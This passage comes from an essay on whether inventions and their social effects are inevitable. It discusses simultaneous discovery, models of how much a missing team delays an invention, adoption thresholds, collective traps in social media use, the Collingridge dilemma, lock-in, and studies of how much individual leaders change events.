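The rest of the gap may come from how people decide whether two inventions are the same. Ogburn and Thomas credited the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years apart. Potter counted the physicist Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor as an earlier effort, although Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time. Potter excluded Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber because Hancock seems to have started by examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

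Counts of simultaneous discoveries can be much higher when they include cases in which the same authors spread their findings over several publications. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classes 64 of 80 papers from a set of Nobel Prize-winning work as simultaneous discoveries, but 30 of the 64 are cases of this kind. The other 34, or 43% of the 80, had an independent counterpart.

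Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to replace case-by-case judgement with citation data. They used an index of how far a paper displaces the work it builds on:

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ).

Here *N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ is the number that cite only the references. A high *D* means later researchers mostly stopped citing the older work. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 influential papers with *D* above 0.2 and treated those that displaced the same earlier paper as versions of one discovery. For instance, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church used different methods to rework Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of formal proof.

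Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, but their method can't establish this. Two papers can replace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, and they may not be independent. For example, the study pairs James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA with one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data.

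More basically, no historical list can include the inventions that nobody made. Suppose that each idea within reach gets a random number of independent discoverers, averaging one. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such random counts, 37% of the ideas get no discoverer, 37% get exactly one and 26% get two or more. Historians see only the ideas that somebody found, and 42% of those would be multiples. That is close to Potter's 38%, yet more than a third of the available ideas would have gone unfound. Li and colleagues found that real discoveries don't follow this formula, because a few have far more discoverers than it predicts. If that is because some ideas attract most of the searchers, even more ideas go unfound for the same average number of discoverers.

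Duplication rates are also biased in the other direction because, as Clancy notes, people who learn of a discovery usually stop trying to make it themselves. Other people may have been working toward many of the discoveries that have only one known discoverer, so low rates of duplication don't prove that those discoverers were irreplaceable.

### What happens if one team drops out

The number of rivals matters because it determines how long the world would have waited without any one of them. Suppose that *n* teams work independently on an invention and that each has a constant chance of success, at a rate of *r* per year. Together they succeed at a rate of *nr*, so the expected wait is 1/(*nr*) years. With one team fewer it is 1/((*n* − 1)*r*). The expected delay from removing a team is the difference:

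1/((*n* − 1)*r*) − 1/(*nr*) = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)*r*).

This is an average over all the teams, most of which would have lost the race anyway. If the missing team would have won, the remaining teams must carry on from when it would have succeeded, and the expected delay rises to 1/((*n* − 1)*r*). The table uses *r* = 0.1, so a team working alone would take ten years on average.

| Teams at the start | Expected wait with all of them | Delay from removing a team at random | Delay from removing the team that would have won |
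|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 5 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 6 weeks | 13 months |

An engineer who resigns in protest and takes the whole team along delays the invention by about six months if theirs was one of five teams working on it, and could delay it by five years if it was one of two. If it was the only team, its departure prevents the invention until somebody else starts.

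The formula also shows that the most famous case is far from typical. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a telephone patent on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design. With two teams at *r* = 0.1, the loser has about a 1 in 3,650 chance of finishing within a day of the winner. People remember Bell and Gray because the finish was so close, but the gap between rivals would typically be much longer.

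In practice, *n* is hard to know. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others were trying and failing. Although he was the sociologist who did most to promote the idea of inevitable discovery, he thought a discovery was inevitable only if enough capable people worked on it. If a funding body cut "wasteful duplication" by giving one grant per problem, it might lose the discovery, at least for a while.

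Teams also differ in ability. Merton described a scientific genius as equivalent to a considerable number of lesser scientists. In the model, if four teams work at a rate of 0.1 a year and a fifth at 0.6, losing the fifth raises the expected wait from 1 year to 2.5. Rivals also may not be independent. If all of them are waiting for the same alloy, losing one makes no difference until the alloy arrives. If four of the five are pursuing a method that can't work, the fifth effectively has no rivals.

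The case of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist, is close to a natural experiment. He left many of his results unpublished, so science went on largely as if he had never found them, and others found them again. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the law of electrical attraction in 1785, a little over a decade after Cavendish had worked it out. But Georg Ohm did not publish his law relating current to voltage until 1827, about 46 years after Cavendish's experiments on it.

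Clancy roughly estimates that if the chance of somebody else publishing an ordinary research idea stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. At 10% a year, which might be more realistic for an important idea, the chance falls to 12%. The estimate is very sensitive to the assumption of a constant rate, which could rise as related knowledge accumulates or fall as researchers move on to other subjects.

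There is more direct but less reliable evidence for the claim that inventions appear soon after they become possible. In another article, excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, Potter asked the AI model Claude to estimate the earliest plausible date for each of 166 historic inventions, and the date by which it would have been straightforward to make. For 90% of them, the second date was within 50 years of the actual one. For inventions after 1900, three-quarters of the gaps were ten years or less. But 30 inventions had an average gap of more than a century, and eight had an average gap of more than a thousand years.

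Potter admits that these dates are an AI's best guesses. Hindsight may also distort them, since an invention can look straightforward once everyone knows how it works. Still, the pattern supports a weaker version of Mechanize's premise, that in modern times most major inventions have been made soon after they became possible. The delays were longest for medical inventions, perhaps because experiments on patients were dangerous. Hanaoka Seishu, the Japanese surgeon who developed a general anaesthetic, blinded his wife while working out the dose.

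### Whether isolated societies invent the same things

A few decades' delay may matter little over ten thousand years, so the comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish seems to offer better evidence about the long run. It supports the claim that broad kinds of technology recur, since farming and writing each began independently in several places. But it also shows how much timing can matter. In 1519 the Spanish had steel swords, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of these. Even if the Aztecs would have invented them in another few thousand years, that would have been too late to help them against the Spanish.

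There are also few fully separate cases to compare, and anyone who looks for similarities between two large societies will find some. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, looked for differences in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to Mechanize. He points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but built no carts or wagons, although the Maya had paved roads, one of which ran almost straight for more than 60 miles. Drago doubts the usual explanation, that they had no animals to pull carts, because people can push wheelbarrows and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

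Porters may have been better than handcarts on steep or broken ground, in which case the Mesoamericans did what was efficient. Even so, the example counts against part of Mechanize's argument. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that different civilisations developed independently. If a wheeled toy counts as having the wheel, then the same invention transformed transport on one side of the Atlantic and was used in toys on the other, so inventing it did not determine its social effect. If a toy doesn't count, a large and inventive civilisation went without one of their standard examples.

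Drago's other cases are techniques that people had and then lost. Greek craftsmen of the second century BC built a geared device for calculating the movements of the heavens, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the knowledge of how to make Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Such gaps are hard to reconcile with a fixed timetable for invention, though they're compatible with the belief that somebody would eventually recover the technique.

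Drago argues that this retreat to "eventually" makes the thesis unfalsifiable, because if a society lacks some technology, a defender can always say that it needed more time. He also accuses Barnett and colleagues of narrowing their claim halfway through, from technologies in general to those that offer a decisive advantage. A defender can then say that any technology people did without can't have been decisive. For example, Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody has developed human cloning, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage and that only one generation has passed since it became feasible.

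This reply may be correct, but the theory has to be made testable, as the selection argument did. A defender would have to say in advance which technologies offer a large advantage and by what date somebody will have developed them. Someone who predicted in 2025 that at least one major economy would automate most of its office work by 2040, despite laws against it, would be taking a much greater risk of being wrong than someone who claimed that "to a first approximation, the future course of civilization has already been fixed."

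Something like the isolation experiment has also happened among modern scientists. Clancy describes research on the First World War, which cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and its allies. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two groups worked on similar subjects before 1914, and their subjects differed more with each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans largely neglected. After contact resumed, the mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

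These groups started from the same knowledge, so the dependency tree alone didn't determine what they did next. But they were separated for only years or decades, and their work may have differed mostly in the details. Clancy would like to know how many of the hundred most-cited Soviet results that stayed behind the Iron Curtain had an American equivalent. That count would be more direct evidence on whether inventions are inevitable than another list of coincidences.

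### What decides which invention comes first

Economists have a theory of which inventions people work on when several are feasible. It is called directed technical change, and Daron Acemoglu did much to develop it. The theory starts from the assumption that firms invest in the research they expect to be most profitable.

Prices affect which technologies inventors choose to develop. Suppose an inventor could design either a device that saves a factory two hours of labour a day or one that saves it 50 kilograms of coal a day. If labour costs £10 an hour and coal costs 30p a kilogram, the labour-saving device is worth £20 a day and the coal-saving device £15, so the inventor will probably start with the first. If a tax doubles the price of coal, the coal-saving device is worth £30 a day, and the inventor will probably start with that one instead, even though the laws of physics and the inventor's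 abilities are the same.

Market size also matters, because a device that a million factories can use justifies more research than one that suits a hundred. In Acemoglu's theory, price and market size can conflict, because high prices draw research towards whatever is scarce, while large markets draw it towards whatever is plentiful. The effect of market size tends to be stronger when buyers can easily substitute one for the other. Research can also reinforce itself, since engineers who have spent ten years improving one kind of engine find it easier to improve that kind again.

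Under the theory, governments can still change the order of inventions through taxes, research grants and purchases. Drago cites renewable energy subsidies and the space race. The American government wanted to reach the Moon for reasons that had little to do with profit, and its spending created an early market for integrated circuits. He also cites the AI industry itself, since OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who didn't expect a return, and Google published the design behind modern language models when secrecy might have been more profitable. He thinks such choices brought advanced AI decades closer. That is difficult to verify, but if he is even partly right, the two-year gap between adequate computing power and GPT-4 depended on people's choices as well as technical limits.

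However, directed technical change often happens without anyone controlling it. High wages encourage labour-saving inventions whether or not anyone wants that, and nobody sets wages across an economy to influence research. In such cases, nobody directs invention, just as nobody directed the spread of farming. But a government does have some control if it taxes coal to get coal-saving machines and reliably gets them.

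Money also can't buy an invention whose prerequisites are missing. Merton's favourite example, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was the problem of finding a ship's longitude. Seafaring countries badly wanted a solution, which led scientists, including Isaac Newton, to study the Moon's motion. But demand could not solve the problem by itself, because Newton's lunar theory depended on his earlier work in mechanics and was limited by the accuracy of astronomical measurements.

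Drago believes that people should use what freedom they have to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against. This is called differential technological development. "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields", he writes. Developing technologies in this order is harder than offering a subsidy, because somebody has to foresee the danger early enough and know which technology would help. Drago accepts that it is difficult.

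Choosing which technologies are invented also requires people to coordinate, and Mechanize's argument treats their ability to do so as more or less fixed. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can only delay. Unlike a stream, though, people can learn to choose their course, and they have built states, scientific academies and treaties that early farmers didn't have. If their ability to form shared goals and act on them keeps growing, a future civilisation might choose among inventions in a way that no past one could, which would make past failures weaker evidence about the future than they seem. But this growth isn't guaranteed. Better coordination within countries can also make them more effective rivals, and Assadi's escape from competition requires coordination between countries.

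### Tools for workers or replacements for them

Mechanize's prediction about AI mainly concerns the form a technology will take, which is the kind of prediction that multiple discovery supports least. Hall and Héroult arrived at nearly the same process, but Church and Turing reached equivalent results by such different routes that Li and colleagues imagine a world in which Church's approach became standard and science advanced anyway. The materials used for early writing also varied, from clay in Mesopotamia to papyrus in Egypt and bamboo in China.

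Barnett and colleagues rely on a separate argument about competition. They expect tools that assist workers to lose in the long run to machines that replace them. A vacuum cleaner, for example, helps a person clean, but the person still has to be in every room. A thousand robots that do the whole job can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues expect the same logic to apply to nearly every job.

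Drago replies that the order of development could affect the result. Workers who fear replacement will pay for tools that keep them competitive, and the market for those tools is largest while most people still earn wages. If automation comes first, these customers lose their incomes, and the tools may never become cheap enough to compete. He also thinks that AI depends on a small number of highly skilled researchers, who could choose to work on something else. Under the formula above, the effect of that choice depends on how many teams would be left.

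Drago finds it odd that a company should recruit people to bring about the inevitable. But this is consistent if Barnett and colleagues believe only that full automation will come eventually, since they say openly that they want it sooner. They can't treat the date as unimportant, though, because they argue that automation would speed up medical cures for people alive today, and a twenty-year delay could mean that those people die before they can be cured. The delay might also give a government time to decide who will own the robots.

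## How separate decisions to adopt a technology add up to changes nobody chose

Most people decide whether to use a new technology separately and for ordinary reasons. A commuter buys a car because it gets her to work 20 minutes sooner. She stops paying bus fares, and if enough of her neighbours do the same, the bus company cuts its service from every ten minutes to every half hour. Passengers who were content with the old service now have a reason to buy cars, and the company loses more fares. Eventually people who never wanted a car need one, although nobody set out to get rid of the bus.

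Changes nobody chose can happen without the rivalry between societies that may have spread farming. The people left behind may also lose community ties as well as a bus service. In a theoretical model by Langtry (2025), new technology leads skilled workers to withdraw from their local community, which harms those who remain. Retraining those who remain can even make them worse off, because it weakens the community's ties further.

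### How one person's choice affects the next

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must do something before that person will do it too. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to also cover strikes, migration and the spread of inventions.

Suppose a town has 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 buys a car whatever the others do. The person with threshold 1 buys one after seeing the first car, the person with threshold 2 buys one after seeing two, and this continues until all 100 people drive. Now suppose the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1. The first person still buys a car, but everyone else needs to see at least two before buying, so the town ends up with one car.

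The average thresholds in these two towns are 49.5 and 49.51, so a survey would find almost no difference between them. Yet a visitor who saw everyone driving in one town and only one person driving in the other would conclude that the first town loved cars and the second did not. Granovetter warned that a group's behavior can be a poor guide to what its members want.

The person with threshold 1 can change the total by 99 cars. That is a great deal of influence, but it isn't control over the result, because using it deliberately would require knowing everyone else's threshold. Most of their neighbours are in a similar position. If the person with threshold 50 had needed 51 cars, the town would have stopped at 50, and that person would have had no way of knowing it.

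The general rule is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

where *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have adopted by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Adoption stops spreading when *F*(*r*) = *r*. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 12.2 percentage points, adoption stalls at about 5% of the population. With a standard deviation of 12.3 points, nearly everyone adopts.

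Real groups are probably less sensitive to small differences than these towns. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in what individuals do reduces this sensitivity. In the second town, for example, somebody might buy a car on a whim. Two cars would satisfy both people with a threshold of 2, and the chain would start again. Randomness therefore makes adoption easier to predict, which could help a government steer it, and reduces the influence of any one resident.

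The last person to adopt a technology may do so only because being the only one without it is unbearable, so thresholds don't measure whether people are glad they joined. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?*, describes a model of this by the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton. In the model, "instigators" join a social network early for visibility and status, and "resistors", who dislike the network, sign up later because by then staying away is worse.

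### Students who would pay to be rid of an app

Some social media users seem to be in this position. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students to put a value on giving up TikTok and Instagram, both alone and together with everyone else at their university.

Experiments in which individuals quit social media can't answer the second question. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who quits for a trial while her friends keep using it. If her friends rarely socialise offline, Alice becomes isolated, and the trial measures what it is like to be off social media while others still use it.

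Bursztyn and colleagues analysed answers from 371 students who used TikTok and 336 who didn't, and from 235 who used Instagram and 25 who didn't, in the summer of 2023. Users first chose repeatedly between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for money, until the researchers knew their minimum price to within $20. A computer would then draw a random offer, and a student selected for the study would get that amount for deactivating if it exceeded their minimum. Students had no reason to exaggerate their minimum, because doing so couldn't raise the offer and might lose them a deal they wanted.

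The students then named a price for leaving when the researchers had also asked all the other participants at their university to leave. Finally, they chose whether to switch off every participant's account, including their own, and said how much money they would give up or need for this. On average, users gave these answers:

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
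| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when others have been asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Non-users would pay even more to have everyone leave, $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

The TikTok answers have the same structure as the game in which two societies both raise armies. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, using TikTok when everyone else does is worth −$24. Since students needed $55 to quit alone, being the only one without it must be worth about −$79. If everyone else quit, a student would still be roughly $39 better off staying than quitting. So the average user gains by staying whatever the others do, but would be better off if everyone quit. Bursztyn and colleagues infer that helping students coordinate may not be enough, and anyone who signed a pledge to quit would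 be tempted to break it.

Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay to have everyone leave the app, but only 46% of Instagram users would. The median Instagram user would have to be paid about $10 to accept everyone leaving. Instagram's average is negative because a minority of users feel strongly, but a campus vote to remove the app would probably fail.

It is harder to judge how seriously to take the sums of money. The campus-wide deactivation never happened because the researchers did not recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance that it would happen at 45% on average, and any one student's choice was very unlikely to decide the outcome. Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their wording may have come close to deception.

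The sample was also self-selected. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and people who like an app are presumably less willing to risk losing it. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. This difference suggests that the average student likes Instagram more than the average participant does, although 39% is still a large minority.

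Another problem is that the answers depended on the question. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Some of the 60% may have wanted to take a break from the app with their friends, but not to get rid of it.

Willingness to pay also doesn't show why somebody wants an app gone. A non-user who would pay to switch off other people's TikTok might feel excluded, or might think TikTok is bad for its users. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, users placed a large positive value on keeping them, so the students weren't hostile to apps in general. They could still have disapproved of social media in particular, but the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist was fear of missing out.

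The finding that many TikTok users would rather everyone left is therefore more reliable than the $24 figure. The finding held up when the researchers changed which respondents they included. They also checked whether the first question had inflated the contrast by not allowing negative prices. Even if everyone who needed no payment to leave alone had really valued the app at −$210, the average payment needed to leave alone would have been $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

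The companies that run the platforms have more control than the students do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues point out in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that a company can attract users by making life worse for people who stay away. For example, TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads. Some of these economists have a commercial interest in this diagnosis because they founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media. If they are right, a platform's owners plan and achieve its growth, and the unhappiness of people who feel they must join is a side effect that helps the owners.

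### Acting before the effects are known

Commuters might have voted to protect the bus if they had known how things would turn out. The British philosopher David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such knowledge tends to come too late. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

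The dilemma can arise even when everyone is careful. Suppose a government faces 20 new technologies and knows that one will do serious harm, but not which one. It can make each one safe now for £1 million, or wait and repair the harmful one later for £15 million. Making all 20 safe costs £20 million, so waiting is cheaper, even though a government that knew which one was harmful would have spent only £1 million. If the later repair cost £30 million, making all 20 safe now would be cheaper.

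Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can easily correct after discovering a mistake, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For example, a city unsure about trams might try a new bus route first, because a bus stop is easier to move than a rail line.

Sometimes people recognise a technology's dangers early but lack the power to stop it. American public-health scientists warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale, but the government did not begin to phase it out until about half a century later.

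Recent forecasts about AI give some idea of how far ahead people can predict. Conditions were favourable for accuracy, since the questions were precise, many forecasters were experts, and most forecasts looked only a year or two ahead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what he and various groups had expected.

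| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
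| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Because most people erred in the same direction, averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error.

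Todd attributes his mistakes partly to splitting the difference between two trends, because progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether that would last. He also failed to appreciate that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. People who miss this see a small improvement and expect another small one.

Some forecasters overestimated progress. According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and later revised that estimate to about 75%. Their scenario was still closer than most forecasts, so foresight was possible. But a government in early 2025 would have had to know to listen to company leaders, who had an interest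 in raising expectations, instead of the superforecasters.

These scores mostly concern what AI can do and how much it earns, and a technology's effects on society may be harder to predict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete as a miss. Only one of its five settled predictions has come true, but it selects the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. That is some evidence that people can foresee social effects, but they can often get a short-term forecast right by predicting that little will change.

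People also respond to a technology in ways that change it. In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer E. A. Lee compares this to steering a car when each turn changes the roads ahead. For example, Facebook changes its users, and they change Facebook. Lee concludes that regulators can at best nudge this process. But a regulator who doesn't know where a nudge will lead has influence rather than control, which is why Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable matters.

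### Keyboards and other hardened choices

Choices become hard to correct when a technology gets more valuable as more people use it. Economists call this increasing returns, and W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s how it can turn a small early lead into a permanent one.

Suppose two kinds of machine, A and B, do the same job. A is worth 10 points to each user and B is worth 12, and either is worth an extra 0.1 points for every person who uses it, because repairs and spare parts become easier to find. If A comes out first and gets 30 users, a newcomer gets about 13 points from A and 12 from B, so they choose A, which makes A more attractive to the next person. Once 100 people use A, each gets 20 points. They would each get 22 if they all used B, but anyone who switched alone would get only about 12.

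The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typewriter makers settled on the layout in the 1870s partly to stop the typebars from jamming. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a layout that he said was much faster. The US Navy reported in the 1940s that retraining typists to use it would soon pay for itself, but hardly anyone switched.

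Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. The Navy study lacked proper controls, and Dvorak, who stood to gain from it, appears to have been involved in the tests. A more careful government study in 1956 found no advantage that would justify retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had competed with many other designs in its early years, so it had not won merely by being first.

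Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about the keyboard itself. A choice can be hard to reverse without being a mistake. If Dvorak's layout is only slightly faster, people may be right not to spend weeks relearning how to type. Similarly, in the example above, each person would gain 2 points if everyone moved from A to B together, but they would do better to stay with A if each lost 5 points by switching.

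Yet much of David's history holds despite their reply. Modern keyboards have no typebars, and a computer user can change the layout in a few seconds, but nearly everyone who types in English still uses an arrangement from the 1870s. Nobody decided that it should outlast the typewriter. Liebowitz and Margolis later distinguished choices that people regret only in hindsight from choices that they could have known were worse and avoided. They thought the avoidable kind was rare, because anyone who notices a better option can profit by organising the switch. Collingridge's dilemma mostly concerns choices regretted only in hindsight, so the dispute over QWERTY does little to settle it.

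Social networks are harder to leave than keyboards, because a person's contacts have to move too. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) treats users' move from Twitter to Bluesky as a rare case of a large, sustained shift, and even then many users left Twitter only partially. Earlier research summarised in *Reddit Rehab* (2025) found that people who tried Mastodon often kept using Twitter as well and eventually went back to it. Each departure also makes a network less useful to those who remain, which can lead more of them to leave. This is Granovetter's process in reverse, and it too can stop after a few people.

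Akerlof, Holden and Thornton argue that a tax equal to the harm each user causes may not break up a harmful network, because no single user's departure makes much difference to the network's size. A government might need to ban the network or set a tax high enough to make it collapse.

Technological momentum, which Dafoe saw in the spread-out American city, is a broader kind of hardening. The historian Thomas Hughes, who developed the idea, thought that society shapes a technological system while it is young, and that the system increasingly shapes society as it grows. One of his cases was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen at very high pressure. This left it with specialised equipment and engineers who wanted to keep using their skills, and in the 1920s it applied them to making petrol from coal. The petrol could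 not compete with cheap imported oil, but in 1933 IG Farben, the combine that by then included BASF, reached an agreement with the Nazi government that guaranteed the petrol's price.

This differs from the keyboard case because particular people had reasons to keep the system going and worked to do so. The same may be true of some household machines. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) attributes electric refrigerators' victory over gas ones to the electricity industry's influence. An engineer or a utility company with a large stake in a system may control its next step, even if nobody controls where it ends up. But momentum only delays some changes. IG Farben might have given up on making petrol from coal if it hadn't found a government that wanted its own supply of fuel.

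### What the plough did to women's work

Some effects of a technology may outlast the technology. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that the plough had influenced what societies expect of women. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is hard to combine with minding small children. She thought that men therefore did most of the field work in plough societies while women worked at home, and that people came to see this division as natural.

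Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested the idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They matched anthropologists' records of how more than a thousand ethnic groups traditionally farmed to modern populations by language. In countries whose people descended mainly from plough users, the share of women in the labour force was roughly 10 to 15 percentage points lower than in countries without that heritage, after allowing for other differences.

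Societies that already confined women to the home might have been quicker to take up the plough. To address this possibility, Alesina and colleagues compared places by the crops that suited their soil and climate. Ploughing helps wheat, barley and rye more than sorghum and millet, and views about women don't affect which of these crops grow well in a place. They again found a link between the plough and less equal roles for men and women. They also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States and found that, among people who grew up in the same country, those whose ancestors used the plough held less equal views of men's and women's roles.

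The weak point is the assumption that crops affected women only through the plough. Land that suits wheat may also have been farmed for longer, or have supported stronger states. Casper Worm Hansen and colleagues (2015) found that societies with a long history of farming of any kind tended to have less equal gender roles, which suggests that effects attributed to the plough may come from other parts of agricultural life. The economist Morgan Kelly has also criticised studies of this type for treating neighbouring societies as independent cases, when they resemble each other for many reasons. This can make a pattern look more certain than it is.

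The evidence from immigrants' children is stronger for the claim that something in their families' past still affects their beliefs than for the claim that the plough was the cause. Even a large effect would not have prevented later change. In the United States, where most people's ancestors used ploughs, the share of married women with paid jobs rose enormously in the twentieth century.

If the explanation is right, though, it is hard to think of a clearer case of change that nobody steered. A farmer who yoked an ox to a plough wanted more grain, and probably got it, but he could not have meant to influence who would work in an office several thousand years later.

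### Whether unplanned means unwanted

People can welcome a result that nobody planned. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design." Nobody designed English, for example, and few of its speakers would want to replace it with a designed language.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known modern case for such unplanned orders. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he imagined that tin had become scarcer because a mine had closed or somebody had found a new use for it. The price rises, and manufacturers around the world use less tin or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know why it is scarce, and they don't need to. Hayek argued that no planner could have instructed them as well, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of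 people, much of it about their own circumstances.

The record of AI forecasts gives this argument some support. Experts can be wrong by decades about when a machine will solve a famous problem, so a ministry that tried to plan society around their forecasts could do a lot of damage. Collingridge's dilemma therefore counts against confident planning as well as against leaving technology alone.

But Hayek's example works because a manufacturer who uses tin has to pay for it. A commuter who gives up the bus pays nothing to the passengers who then wait half an hour, and a student who joins TikTok pays nothing to the classmate who feels left out. Prices can't make people take account of these harms, because the harms have no price. Hayek later also defended inherited customs by arguing that groups with useful customs had grown and prospered. Early farmers are a problem for this argument, because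 their groups grew even though many of their members ate worse than foragers had.

We can only find out whether people want an unplanned result by looking at the particular case. In the surveys by Bursztyn and colleagues, 57% of the students said they would prefer a world without TikTok, and 58% said the same of Instagram. The students had no more say in the spread of map apps, but only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

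## How much single people have changed the course of events

A student who joins TikTok can do little about its hold on her university. A dictator, a king or a famous scientist may have far more influence, and people have argued about how much for two centuries. The Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle thought world history was the biography of great men. Leo Tolstoy thought great men were only labels for events that no one could influence. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, thought historical conditions produce a leader whenever one is needed, so that "in default of a Napoleon, another would have filled his place."

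Engels may have been right about Napoleon, but nobody can check by rerunning French history without him. Prominent people also owe their positions partly to circumstances. American voters tend to re-elect presidents during booms, and coups are rarer in countries that are growing quickly. So if long-serving leaders preside over strong economies, growth may be keeping them in office rather than resulting from their leadership. Economists have therefore looked for events that remove or select powerful people more or less by chance.

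### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000 of natural causes or in accidents, which rarely depend on the state of the economy. They compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with its average growth in the five years after. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times, but the variance of the change was 31% higher.

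From this they estimated *θ*, the effect on yearly growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average:

*θ*² = (*J* − 1)*σ*² / [*T*(1 − *ρ*)].

Here *J* is the variance around deaths divided by the normal variance (1.31), *σ* is the typical yearly fluctuation in growth (6 percentage points), *T* is the number of years on each side (five), and *ρ* is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If *ρ* is zero, *θ* is about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make a country about 16% richer over ten years. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true effect is larger.

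Growth was as likely to fall as to rise, so the average change was close to zero. In two of the most dramatic cases, China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year afterwards, while Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4% a year. In many of the other countries, growth changed little.

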